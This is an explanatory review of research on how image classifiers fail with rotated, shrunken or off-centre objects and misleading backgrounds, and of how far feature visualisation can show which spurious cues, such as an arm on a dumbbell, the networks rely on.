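For *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, and rendered them on a plain background. Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, recognised 83% of the renders in ordinary views. When the researchers chose each object's rotation, position and distance at random, the network classified the median object correctly only 3.09% of the time.

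This figure reflects more than rotation, because many of the random placements also made the object very small. Most of the correct answers came from objects close to the camera. In a more controlled test, the researchers started from poses that the network recognised and randomly changed one quantity at a time. The network then failed 81% to 83% of the time when the object tilted forwards or sideways, 69% when it turned around its vertical axis, 81% when its distance changed and 42% when it moved horizontally.

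Adding misclassified poses to the training pictures helped mainly with the 3D models shown in those pictures. The error rate of AlexNet, an older network, fell from 99.7% to 6.7% on new random poses of the same 30 models, but was still 89.2% on seven other models. A later experiment with aeroplanes by Cooper and colleagues suggests one reason, since tolerance of different poses carried over to new objects better when the network had seen many different objects from every side.

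Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on real photographs in *ObjectNet*. They paid online workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, and randomly assigned each photograph one of four rooms, three camera angles and 50 rotations. An outline on the worker's phone showed how to hold or place the object. The dataset contains 50,000 pictures from 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. On these shared classes, networks trained on ImageNet performed 40–45% worse than on ImageNet's own pictures.

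The rooms, angles and rotations all varied at once, so the overall drop does not show how much each contributed. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) points out that the dataset is also biased, because it contains only indoor, movable objects that many people own.

### Very large training sets

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks on 17 rendered objects, including a forklift and a park bench. They used only objects that ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright, then turned each one in two-degree steps around one axis at a time. Every network did worse once the object was more than 10 degrees from upright. The drop ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and averaged 29.5.

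Networks trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs generally did worst, and those first trained on 14 million did better. The best were trained on 300 million or more. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a large convolutional network, had the smallest drop, 14.5 points. Even this network made mistakes that a person probably would not, such as labelling a cannon turned by 90 degrees as a harp.

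These networks differ in more than the amount of training data. A smaller EfficientNet trained on the same 300 million pictures did no better than many networks trained on far fewer. The SWAG networks, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, did not beat EfficientNet-L2. Training for both EfficientNets included random rotations and slants, whereas SWAG's included only crops and flips.

Changes of pose and size together are harder than either alone. Abbas and Deny could predict most networks' accuracy on objects that were both rotated and shrunken with a simple product:

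P(correct, rotated and shrunken) = P(correct, rotated) × P(correct, shrunken).

A network that recognises 80% of rotated objects and 70% of shrunken ones would therefore recognise about 56% of objects with both changes. EfficientNet-L2 scored about 75% in this condition, the highest score of the 38 networks.

Ordinary changes of viewpoint reduced accuracy much less. The researchers also tested the networks on real objects from ten classes, using frames from videos filmed by people walking around each object. These videos showed the objects from every side but not upside down. Average accuracy was 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same classes, and four networks with very large training sets did nearly as well on the video frames as on the photographs.

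### People and networks

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared people and networks on the same 147 rendered pictures without backgrounds. The pictures showed objects from 51 classes, either upright or rotated. Each came with a choice of two names, so guessing would be right half the time. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern that interrupted further processing. All 24 then repeated the test with no time limit, averaging about two seconds per picture.

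| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

With enough time, people recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones. They did about as badly as the classifiers only when limited to 40 milliseconds. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people need the extra time to gather more evidence or to pass signals back and forth between brain areas. The classifiers process every picture in a single pass of fixed length.

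The choice of pictures put the classifiers at a disadvantage. The researchers picked 45 of the 96 rotated pictures because EfficientNet-L2 had misclassified them, and other networks tend to make similar mistakes. This explains only part of the gap between the classifiers and people. On the other 51 pictures, which EfficientNet-L2 had classified correctly, the five classifiers averaged 80.0% and people with unlimited time scored nearly 100%.

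Similar accuracy at 40 milliseconds did not mean similar mistakes. To compare mistakes, the researchers used a measure called error consistency,

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of pictures on which two viewers are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. If two viewers are each right 70% of the time, chance alone makes them agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of the pictures. Actual agreement on 79% would give a κ of 0.5. The networks were significantly more consistent with one another than with people. All five, for example, labelled a rotated stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people chose correctly even after a 40-millisecond glimpse.

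Gemini, a multimodal model, came close to human accuracy on this test. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that such models may compare the two names with the picture before answering, as people can, or that Gemini's training data may have been different. The first explanation cannot be enough on its own, because GPT-4o and Claude also received both names and did worse. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for newer ones.

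### Does the background take over?

Alcorn and Ollikka left out the background so that only the object could affect the answer. Their results show that recognition can fail without a misleading background. Across all the random poses, Inception-v3 misclassified Alcorn's 30 objects into 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Abbas and Deny come closer to an answer because they rendered each object on two photographs of suitable scenes as well as on plain grey. Most networks became less accurate when grey replaced the scenes behind rotated objects, so they had been getting useful information from the background. The best networks became more accurate. They also did better when the whole picture was rotated than when only the object was, whereas most of the weaker networks did worse.

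The researchers conclude that the mismatch between a turned object and an upright scene confuses the best networks. Another possible reason is that some of these networks had trained on rotated photographs, but this would not explain the result for the SWAG networks, which had not trained on them.

The experiment shows that most of the networks used the background when the object's pose was unfamiliar, but not that they relied on it more than they did for upright objects. It also cannot show the background overriding the object, because every scene suited its object. A direct test would place upright and turned objects on backgrounds typical of other classes and count how often the network predicted the background's class in each case.

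### Size and position in ImageNet

Fatima and colleagues began their study of size and position by measuring how large and how central the labelled objects are in ImageNet. For each class, they took the average of two quantities over all its labelled objects:

size score = average of (h · w) / (H · W),

centredness score = average of 1 − max(|Δx|, |Δy|).

Here h and w are the height and width of the box around the object, and H and W are those of the picture. Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the centres of the object and the picture. If these distances are fractions of the picture's width and height, an object centred 0.3 to the right and 0.1 above the middle scores 0.7.

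Most classes had highly centred objects, and the boxes covered about half the picture on average. This is more than the 35.8% that ImageNet's organisers reported, perhaps because the two teams averaged differently. The class "toyshop" scored highest for both centredness and size, "volleyball" scored lowest for centredness, and "balance beam" scored lowest for size.

When the researchers removed the objects and filled the gaps, the ConvNeXt network still predicted the original label more often for classes with small or off-centre objects. The correlation was weak, and was strongest when they multiplied the scores for size and position. Classes differ in many other ways, so the correlation cannot show that size is the cause. Balance beams, for example, are thin, but they also usually appear in gymnasiums, which are distinctive places.

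### The same object at three sizes

To change size and position directly, Fatima and colleagues pasted each object onto a filled-in background of 224 by 224 pixels. They used squares of 56, 84 or 112 pixels, which cover 4/64, 9/64 and 16/64 of the picture. The object appeared in the centre or the top right corner, on its original background or a random one, which gives four groups at each size. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that scores 76.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

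| Share of picture | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/64 | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| 9/64 | 56.5% | 52.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| 16/64 | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |

Swapping the background behind a centred object reduced the network's accuracy from 38.6% to 8.7% at the smallest size, a relative loss of 77%. The relative loss was 50% at the middle size and 29% at the largest. In percentage points, the losses at the two smaller sizes were similar (29.9 and 28.0), but accuracy on the smallest objects was lower to begin with, so the drop was a larger share of it.

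Position mattered much less than size for this network. Moving the object to the corner cost at most about six points.

Five other pretrained networks showed the same pattern. They lost between 66% and 91% of their accuracy at the smallest size, and between 16% and 37% at the largest. ConvNeXt lost the least at both sizes.

A simplified calculation shows why area might matter so much. Before computing its class scores, a network such as ResNet-50 averages its final features over all positions in the picture. Suppose that the object covers a share a of the positions and the background covers the rest. Let m_o be the amount by which the object's features favour the correct class over the background's class, and m_b the amount by which the background's features favour its own class. The correct class then gets the higher score if

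a · m_o > (1 − a) · m_b.

When the object fills 16/64 of the picture, its features have to be more than 3 times as strong as the background's, and at 4/64 they have to be more than 15 times as strong. This is a simplification, because in real networks the features at one position also depend on the surrounding area.

Shrinking an object also removes detail, which makes it harder to recognise on any background. When Abbas and Deny shrank objects on plain grey, accuracy fell severely for most networks, though only slightly for the best. Some of the decline down each column of the table is therefore unrelated to the background. The object has the same number of pixels on the original and random backgrounds, so the loss of detail cannot by itself explain the difference between them, but it does give the background more influence.

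The smallest objects still contain enough detail for a network to recognise most of them. After further training on equal numbers of pictures from every combination of size, position and background, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 54.6% of the smallest centred objects on random backgrounds and 62.3% on their own backgrounds. But this network may have learned to detect the pasted square, which would not help it with natural photographs.

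### Backgrounds that strongly suggest another class

Fatima and colleagues made a second version of the test whose backgrounds were more misleading. The objects came from ten animal classes, mostly dogs, that networks rarely predict when the animal is absent. The backgrounds came from classes such as "snorkel", "volleyball" and "geyser", which ConvNeXt often predicts from the background alone.

Even when the animal filled a quarter of the picture, ConvNeXt's accuracy fell from 83.2% on the original background to 45.4% on a misleading one, and to 17.0% when the animal was in the corner. Position can therefore matter a great deal when the background is strongly associated with another class. ResNet-50 classified none of the smallest animals correctly when they were in the corner of a misleading background.

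The published scores count correct answers and do not show how often a network chose the background's class instead. Individual examples suggest that this happens. ConvNeXt recognised a goldfish at 112 pixels but labelled the picture "sea lion" when the researchers shrank the fish to 84. It also recognised a tench in the centre of a picture but labelled the picture "zucchini" when the fish was off-centre.

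The pasted squares also have some problems. The researchers copied the whole box around each object, so a picture with a random background still contains a little of the object's original surroundings. Fitting every box into a square presumably also distorted long, thin objects. And if ImageNet's annotators left any copies of an object unboxed, those copies stayed in the "empty" background and may have raised accuracy on it.

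Cutting out the object's silhouette would avoid the first problem. When the researchers tried this with an automatic tool, accuracy fell on both types of background. They attribute the fall to poor cut-outs of small and thin objects, although losing the remaining surroundings may also have contributed. Size still had an effect, with a ResNet-50 losing 77% of its accuracy on the smallest centred silhouettes and 43% on the largest. The corresponding losses for pasted squares were 74% and 23%.

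### Heavier augmentation

More data augmentation can raise a network's overall accuracy while lowering its accuracy on small objects in unfamiliar places. Fatima and colleagues compared the ResNet-50 in the table with one trained on more heavily altered pictures, using methods that included erasing random areas, blending pairs of pictures and pasting a piece of one picture into another. Accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 76.1% to 80.3%, but accuracy on objects in the corner of a random background fell at every object size.

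| Share of picture | Corner, random background: ordinary training | Corner, random background: heavier augmentation | Centre, random background: ordinary training | Centre, random background: heavier augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/64 | 7.0% | 4.5% | 8.7% | 13.2% |
| 9/64 | 27.4% | 20.0% | 28.4% | 33.3% |
| 16/64 | 46.6% | 36.4% | 46.6% | 45.1% |

The researchers suggest that standard augmentation may emphasise spurious features because it does not account for them. CutMix, one of the methods, could have a more specific effect. It pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and divides the label between their classes by area, so if the rectangle covers a quarter of the picture, its class gets a quarter of the label and the background's class gets the rest. A network trained this way learns to favour the background's class in pictures much like those in the test. However, CutMix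 also puts rectangles in the centre, so this does not explain why accuracy rose on the smaller centred objects.

The result depends on a single pair of networks. Another ResNet-50 in the same study had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs (80.2%) but scored 55.6% on the largest objects in the corner of a random background, higher than either network in the pair. Testing whether heavier augmentation generally has this effect would require several networks trained with each method.

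### Hard ImageNet

Some ImageNet classes consist largely of small or off-centre objects in distinctive surroundings. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Hard ImageNet*, studied 15 such classes, including "ski", "snorkel", "hockey puck" and "space bar". They chose classes for which workers had judged all five of one network's most important features to be spurious; object size was not a criterion.

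Workers outlined the objects so that the researchers could remove them. A ResNet-50 with its last layer retrained for these 15 classes classified 94.3% of the original pictures correctly. It still gave the original label to 75.9% of the pictures when grey filled the object's outline, to 69.4% when a grey box covered the object, and to 67.4% when a piece of neighbouring background covered it. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

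The setting makes it fairly easy to tell 15 such classes apart, since a swimming pool looks very different from an ice rink. But a small vision transformer choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes still gave the original label more than half the time. Adding noise to the background also often lowered accuracy more than adding it to the object.

Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the networks have not really learned to detect these objects, but their figures support only the weaker conclusion that the background is usually enough for classification. Removing the object still lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 18 to 27 points, although some of the drop may be because the edited pictures look unnatural.

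The objects were much smaller and less central than those in a comparison set of more typical classes. The usual preparation for testing resizes a picture and keeps only its centre. This sometimes removed the object entirely, so a network could get the right answer only from the surroundings. But the networks also relied on spurious features for howler monkeys and baseball players, which were relatively large and central. The researchers suspect that dense foliage and a green playing field are very easy to recognise.

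### Trying many crops

If small objects and distracting surroundings cause many errors, cropping closer to the object should correct some of them. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) resized each picture to 36 scales and took nine crops at each, for a total of 324 versions. They counted a picture as correctly classified if a network gave an accepted label to at least one version. By this count, a vision transformer classified 98.91% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly, compared with 82.59% with the standard crop alone.

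The 98.91% is an upper bound on what better framing could achieve, not an accuracy, because picking the successful crop requires already knowing the label. One crop of a snail picture produced the answer "snail", but others produced "submarine", "quill" and "snowplow". A program with no information about the picture would score 32.4% on the same measure if it guessed a different class for each of the 324 versions.

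Even a very poor classifier can score well if it gets enough attempts. Suppose that a network has a 2% chance of being right on each crop, and that the crops are independent. The chance that at least one of 324 answers is right is

1 − 0.98³²⁴ ≈ 99.9%.

Real crops of one picture overlap and are far from independent, so this does not describe the networks in the study, but it does show why the number of attempts matters. With only the 36 most useful combinations of scale and position, the vision transformer reached 97.88%, whereas random guessing would reach 3.6%. This result is better evidence that networks can recognise most of the pictures when the framing is right. As in Janouskova and colleagues' cropping experiment, the larger object and the missing background may both have helped.

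ResNet-50 classified 36.2% of ObjectNet pictures correctly with the standard crop, and 76.8% when a picture counted as correct if any of 324 crops gave the right label. The second measure is lenient, because ObjectNet has only 313 classes and 324 different guesses would always include the right one. Even so, the network misclassified nearly a quarter of the pictures at every scale and position tried, possibly because of the objects' unusual poses.

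Taesiri and colleagues also found that central crops worked much better than off-centre ones on ObjectNet, so a network could improve its ObjectNet score by relying more on the middle of the picture, without getting any better at recognising objects in unusual poses.

Applying the same crop to every picture doesn't require knowing the labels, so the result is a real accuracy. On the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A, enlarging every picture and keeping the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from about 0.1% to 14.6%. This helped all the networks trained on ImageNet but not CLIP, which seems to need some background around an object to recognise it.

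## Images synthesised to show what a network looks for

Experiments with pasted objects test only the cues that researchers thought of in advance, but feature visualisation can reveal others. A program synthesises an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron or produces a high score for a chosen class. People then examine the image for anything unexpected, such as an arm in an image synthesised for the class "dumbbell".

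### The dumbbells of 2015

In June 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues published four synthesised pictures of dumbbells to show how visualisation can reveal that a network has learned something unintended. The dumbbells appeared with a muscular weightlifter's arm attached. The researchers concluded that the network had not fully separated the dumbbell from the person lifting it. They guessed that its training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm, and suggested that visualisation could help engineers correct such mistakes.

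They did not identify the network or count how many of its training photographs showed an arm, so the explanation remained a guess. They also did not report how the network classified photographs of dumbbells by themselves. The guess is also stronger than necessary, because in the earlier odds calculation a missing arm outweighed a dumbbell-like shape even though arms accompanied only 90% of the dumbbells.

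### Climbing the gradient of a class score

Training changes a network's parameters to suit a fixed set of photographs. Feature visualisation keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image. The program starts from random noise, computes how the class score s_k would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the score:

new image = old image + η × gradient of s_k with respect to the image.

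It then repeats this step many times.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better images by raising the class score than by raising the class probability. One possible reason is that a program can raise the probability by lowering the other classes' scores. In the cutlery example, scores of 2 for fork, 1 for spoon and 0 for knife gave "fork" a probability of 0.67. If the scores for spoon and knife both fall to −2, the probability rises to about 0.96, although the image contains no more evidence of a fork.

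Without further restrictions, the program produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that excite the network strongly, much like an adversarial example. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty R for unnatural images and look for the image x that maximises

s_k(x) − λ · R(x),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. One common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels that reads 0 1 0 1 0 1 has a total of 5, whereas 0 0 0 1 1 1 has a total of 1, so speckle costs more than a single edge. The penalty also discourages genuine edges to some extent. Mordvintsev and colleagues used a restriction of this general kind in 2015, requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated.

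The program can also alter the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the network after these changes keep growing. For most of the images in *Feature Visualization*, the program took 2,560 steps. At each step, it shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The researchers also represented the image as a sum of waves instead of separate pixels, which makes fine patterns form more slowly.

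### Tolerance that the method builds in

Because of the random alterations, the program no longer searches for the image with the highest score. It searches, roughly, for the image with the highest average score over all the alterations τ:

E[s_k(τ(x))] − λ · R(x).

Suppose one pattern scores 20 when exactly upright but only 2 after a slight rotation, while another scores 12 either way. If the program rotates the image in nine steps out of ten, the first pattern averages 3.8 and the second 12. The program will produce the second pattern, even though the network responds more strongly to the first when upright.

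A synthesised image is poor evidence that a network tolerates small shifts, rotations and changes of size, because the method has filtered out patterns that don't survive them. These changes are too small to explain an image that shows forks at several very different angles. Such an image would suggest that the network has detectors for forks at those angles, as InceptionV1 does for curves and dogs' heads, but it would not show that the network recognises a fork at every angle.

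As with data augmentation, the alterations leave contextual cues such as the arm in place.

### Several poses and settings in one class

A single synthesised image can hide how varied a class is. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) gives the example of bell peppers, which appear in ImageNet in different colours, whole or cut, alone or in groups. When the program starts from noise, nothing determines which kind of picture it will produce, so different parts of the image may develop towards different kinds. The result can mix colours, viewpoints and sizes that never occur together. It may also contain repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies, because adding another head raises the score just as improving an existing one does.

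Nguyen and his co-authors gave the program a different starting point for each kind of picture within a class. They arranged the class's roughly 1,300 training photographs on a two-dimensional map according to the network's late-layer features, then divided the map into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre and started the program from this blurred average instead of noise. For "grocery store", the program produced separate images of rows of fruit, a cashier and a shopfront. For "pool table", it produced images of balls close up on green felt and of whole tables in different surroundings.

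Applied to dumbbells, this method might reveal a kind without arms that a single image did not show. But the blurred average could already contain an arm, so an arm in the finished image would be weaker evidence that arms raise the dumbbell score.

*Feature Visualization* takes another approach, synthesising several images at once and rewarding them for being different. For each image a, the program computes a table G_a that records how strongly each pair of detectors responds in the same places. It then adds the following term to the quantity it maximises:

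− Σ over pairs of images a and b of cos(G_a, G_b),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is highest when two tables have the same pattern. In one example, a single image suggested that a neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. The more varied set included images without eyes, which suggested that the neuron mainly detected the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. However, the pressure to be different can also introduce irrelevant details, so an arm in only one of several dumbbell images would not mean much.

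### Activation atlases

An activation atlas maps the combinations of features that a network computes across a collection of photographs, rather than showing what raises one class score. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) fed a million ImageNet training photographs to InceptionV1 and recorded the responses of all the neurons in a layer at one random position in each photograph. They arranged the million lists of responses on a flat map, with similar lists close together, and divided the map into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the lists and synthesised an image that would produce responses similar to the average.

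They also estimated which class each cell supports. If h is a list of responses at one position, its contribution to the score of class k is approximately

h · (gradient of s_k with respect to h).

For example, if a neuron's response is 2 and increasing it by 1 would raise the "hammer" score by 0.3, the neuron contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The researchers averaged these contributions over all the photographs in a cell.

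In a middle layer, cells that showed only water supported "starfish" and "sea lion" as well as "seashore". Cells that showed people supported "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". Very few ImageNet classes name a kind of person, but people appear in many of the photographs, and the network had developed features for them that contribute to the scores of things people hold and wear. The features that supported "fireboat" included windows, cranes and water. The windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly, so the water presumably helps the network tell the two apart.

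These are average effects of small changes in the responses, and they do not show how often a person in the picture determines whether the network answers "hammer". Carter and colleagues tested some of the associations by comparing the atlases of similar classes and pasting small pictures of whatever distinguished them into photographs. Noodles distinguished "wok" from "frying pan", but pasting them next to a frying pan lowered the "frying pan" score less than the patches in the other examples lowered the original class's score. A baseball pasted next to a grey whale changed the answer to "great white shark", apparently because the same detector responds to red stitching and to a shark's teeth and mouth. Baseballs don't normally accompany sharks, so this error came from visual resemblance, not context.

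The researchers tried ten patches for each such comparison on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about two photographs out of five, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They also tried patches of random noise, because any patch might hide part of the original object. Some of the associations suggested by the atlases therefore also affected how the network classified photographs. But the researchers chose the comparisons by eye and tested only one network, so these figures don't show how often such cues mislead classifiers in general.

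### From an arm in the image to reliance on arms

To conclude from a synthesised image that a classifier relies on arms, one has to make several assumptions:

1. The arm-like shape in the image excites the network's features for arms.
2. The program added the shape because it raised the "dumbbell" score.
3. Arms also raise the score in real photographs.
4. They raise it enough to change some of the network's answers.
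5. The network often fails to recognise a dumbbell when there is no arm.

People can misread what they see. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), participants named features of vision models after seeing synthesised images, heat maps and photographs, and some of their names were confident but inaccurate. This is probably a minor problem for the dumbbell images, because an arm is fairly easy to recognise.

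It is also reasonable to think that the arm raised the score, because a rule that neighbouring pixels should be correlated would not particularly favour arms. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an advantage of synthesised images over photographs that excite a neuron, since an arm in a photograph may merely accompany whatever the neuron detects. However, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) warn in *VITAL* that synthesised images can also contain irrelevant features, such as grass in an image for a neuron that detects birds' beaks. Researchers could test whether the arm matters by erasing it from the finished image and measuring how far the score falls.

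The image is much less informative about the size of the effect. The program will add anything that raises the score by more than it raises the penalty. Suppose a dumbbell shape adds 10 to the score, while an arm adds 0.5 to the score and 0.2 to the penalty. The program will still draw the arm, and the image may look much the same as if the arm had added 5 to the score. The image also doesn't show that the arm is necessary, because the combination with the highest score can contain more than the network needs for a correct answer.

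The 2015 images are therefore evidence that adding an arm raised the score under that program and penalty. Finding out whether arms matter in photographs, and whether the network can recognise the object without them, requires a different kind of test.

### Crossing the object with the arm

A direct test uses four kinds of photograph: a dumbbell with an arm, a dumbbell alone, an arm alone, and neither. The table gives invented results for three networks. Each number is the "dumbbell" score minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive number means the network classifies the photograph as "dumbbell".

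| | Dumbbell and arm | Dumbbell only | Arm only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | 5 | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| **Network B** | 4 | −1 | 1 | −4 |
| **Network C** | 5 | −2 | −3 | −4 |

If m(dumbbell, arm) is the number in a cell, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, then the main effect of the arm is the average difference it makes:

½ [ (m(1,1) − m(1,0)) + (m(0,1) − m(0,0)) ].

The interaction is how much more difference the arm makes when there is a dumbbell:

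(m(1,1) − m(1,0)) − (m(0,1) − m(0,0)).

In network A, the arm adds 3 whether or not a dumbbell is present, so its main effect is 3 and the interaction is 0. The dumbbell adds 6. This network uses arms as evidence but still recognises a dumbbell on its own. In network B, the arm adds 5 and the dumbbell adds 3, again with no interaction. This network misses dumbbells shown without an arm and classifies an arm alone as a dumbbell.

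In network C, the arm adds 7 with a dumbbell present but only 1 without one, so its main effect is 4 and the interaction is 6. This network has learned something closer to "a dumbbell in someone's hand". Like network B, it misses dumbbells that appear alone, but it does not classify an arm alone as a dumbbell.

All three networks give their highest value when both the dumbbell and the arm are present. Feature visualisation would therefore produce an arm for all three, unless the image penalty outweighs the gain from including it. Yet only B and C fail on dumbbells without arms, and only B classifies an arm alone as a dumbbell.

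Real photographs would avoid the flaws of edited ones in this test. A researcher could photograph a person holding a dumbbell, the same dumbbell on a stand, the person in the same pose with an empty hand, and the empty room. Repeating this with many people, dumbbells and rooms would show whether the result is general. Replacing the arm with another object in further photographs would show whether the network responds to the arm specifically. Carter and colleagues used patches to add a cue to pictures of an object, but did not test the cue with the object removed.

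### Whether networks process synthesised images like photographs

An arm might raise the score in a synthesised image through different neurons from those that respond to arms in photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for such differences in InceptionV1. They synthesised images for its classes and compared the neurons' responses to these images and to photographs. Their measure was rank correlation, which is high when the same neurons respond most strongly to both. They put the result for each layer on a common scale:

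similarity = (r_synth − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

Here r_synth compares photographs of a class with images synthesised for that class, r_same compares photographs of the same class with each other, and r_diff compares photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means a synthesised image resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of another class would.

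The similarity was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The researchers conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs. This conclusion may be too strong, because the correlation gives every neuron in a layer equal weight. A synthesised image could excite the few neurons that matter most for a class and still have a low similarity. But the result makes it risky to assume that an arm has the same effect in a photograph as in a synthesised image.

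Geirhos and his co-authors also proved a more general limit. Let f be a function that gives each possible image a value between 0 and 1, such as a class probability. Suppose that feature visualisation finds the images with the highest and lowest values, f_max and f_min. Guessing the midpoint of these values for any other image gives an error of at most (f_max − f_min)/2. If all one otherwise knows is that f is a neural network, no method can guarantee a smaller maximum error, or guarantee to tell whether another image's value is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

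Networks A and C both give their maximum score of 5 to an image with a dumbbell and an arm, and their minimum of −4 to an image with neither. Perfect visualisations of these extremes could therefore be identical for the two networks, even though they respond differently to a dumbbell alone. Network A gives it 2, which is closer to the maximum, and network C gives it −2, which is closer to the minimum.

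The proof concerns guarantees for all possible networks, so visualisations could still be useful guides to the networks people train. The researchers recommend using visualisations to find hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always together with other methods. They also showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations misleading with little effect on its accuracy on photographs.

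### How well people can use the images

Synthesised images help people predict what excites a neuron, but photographs work at least as well. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed ten people reference images for a detector in InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would also excite it strongly. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised references and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures with a single reference image were 65% and 73%.

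That task is fairly easy, because the two photographs could differ in many ways. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a task closer to the question about arms. They took a photograph that strongly excited a detector, made two copies with a different square area covered in each, and asked which copy would excite the detector more. To answer, the 323 online participants had to work out which part of the photograph mattered. They were right about 67% of the time with synthesised references, 66% to 67% with photographs or other references, and 60% with no references. The synthesised images therefore added only about seven percentage points and had no clear advantage over photographs.

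Larger networks do not seem easier to understand in this way. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine models in another experiment with people and found no benefit from larger models or larger datasets. Some of the newest models appeared harder to interpret than older ones. None of these three experiments asked people to find a spurious feature, so they are only indirect evidence of how useful the images are for that purpose.

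### Methods for larger networks

The procedure in *Feature Visualization* works poorly on many newer networks, where fine patterns take over the image despite the penalties. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, introduced a method called MACO that prevents this more directly. It represents the image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie). If r is the list of magnitudes and φ the list of phases, the image is

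x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns the waves back into pixels. The program fixes r at its average over ordinary photographs and changes only φ. Fine patterns therefore cannot become stronger than they usually are in photographs.

Fel and colleagues repeated the covered-area test for class scores, using 174 participants and three networks. People predicted the networks' responses better with MACO images than with images from the older method, which did not help significantly more than showing no images. But the researchers caution that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation, and that revealing a spurious feature may require an unnatural image. MACO also works on random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average, so it favours features that still activate the network when much of the image is missing. More recently, *Zero-Shot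 Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) used MACO to visualise the neurons behind a particular prediction.

VITAL adjusts an image so that the responses inside the network resemble those to real photographs. For each detector, it sorts the responses at all positions by size and compares them with the sorted responses to photographs of the class. If the responses to a photograph are 0, 0, 1 and 5, an image with responses of 5, 5, 5 and 5 is a poor match, so the method discourages repeated fragments. The table shows how often ResNet-50 and CLIP recognised the intended class in images that each method synthesised for ResNet-50.

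| Images | ResNet-50 correct | CLIP correct |
|---|---|---|
| Method from *Feature Visualization* | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

Görgün and colleagues also found that 58 participants could understand VITAL's images more easily. For class scores, however, the method copies statistics from a random selection of training photographs. If most dumbbell photographs contain an arm, the image will tend to include one whether or not it affects the score. The researchers can reduce this problem by weighting each response by its estimated relevance to the target, which they do mainly for neurons inside the network. With this weighting, they found that some of the neurons most relevant to "pineapple" detected groups of fruit, which appear in many of the training photographs.

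Image generators create a similar difficulty. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts the text prompt of Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from descriptions, until the resulting picture strongly excites a classifier. The pictures are realistic, but Stable Diffusion might add an arm to a dumbbell simply because the dumbbell pictures it was trained on usually included one. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that a prompt cannot carry all the information about what excites a neuron, and proposes a method that doesn't use one.

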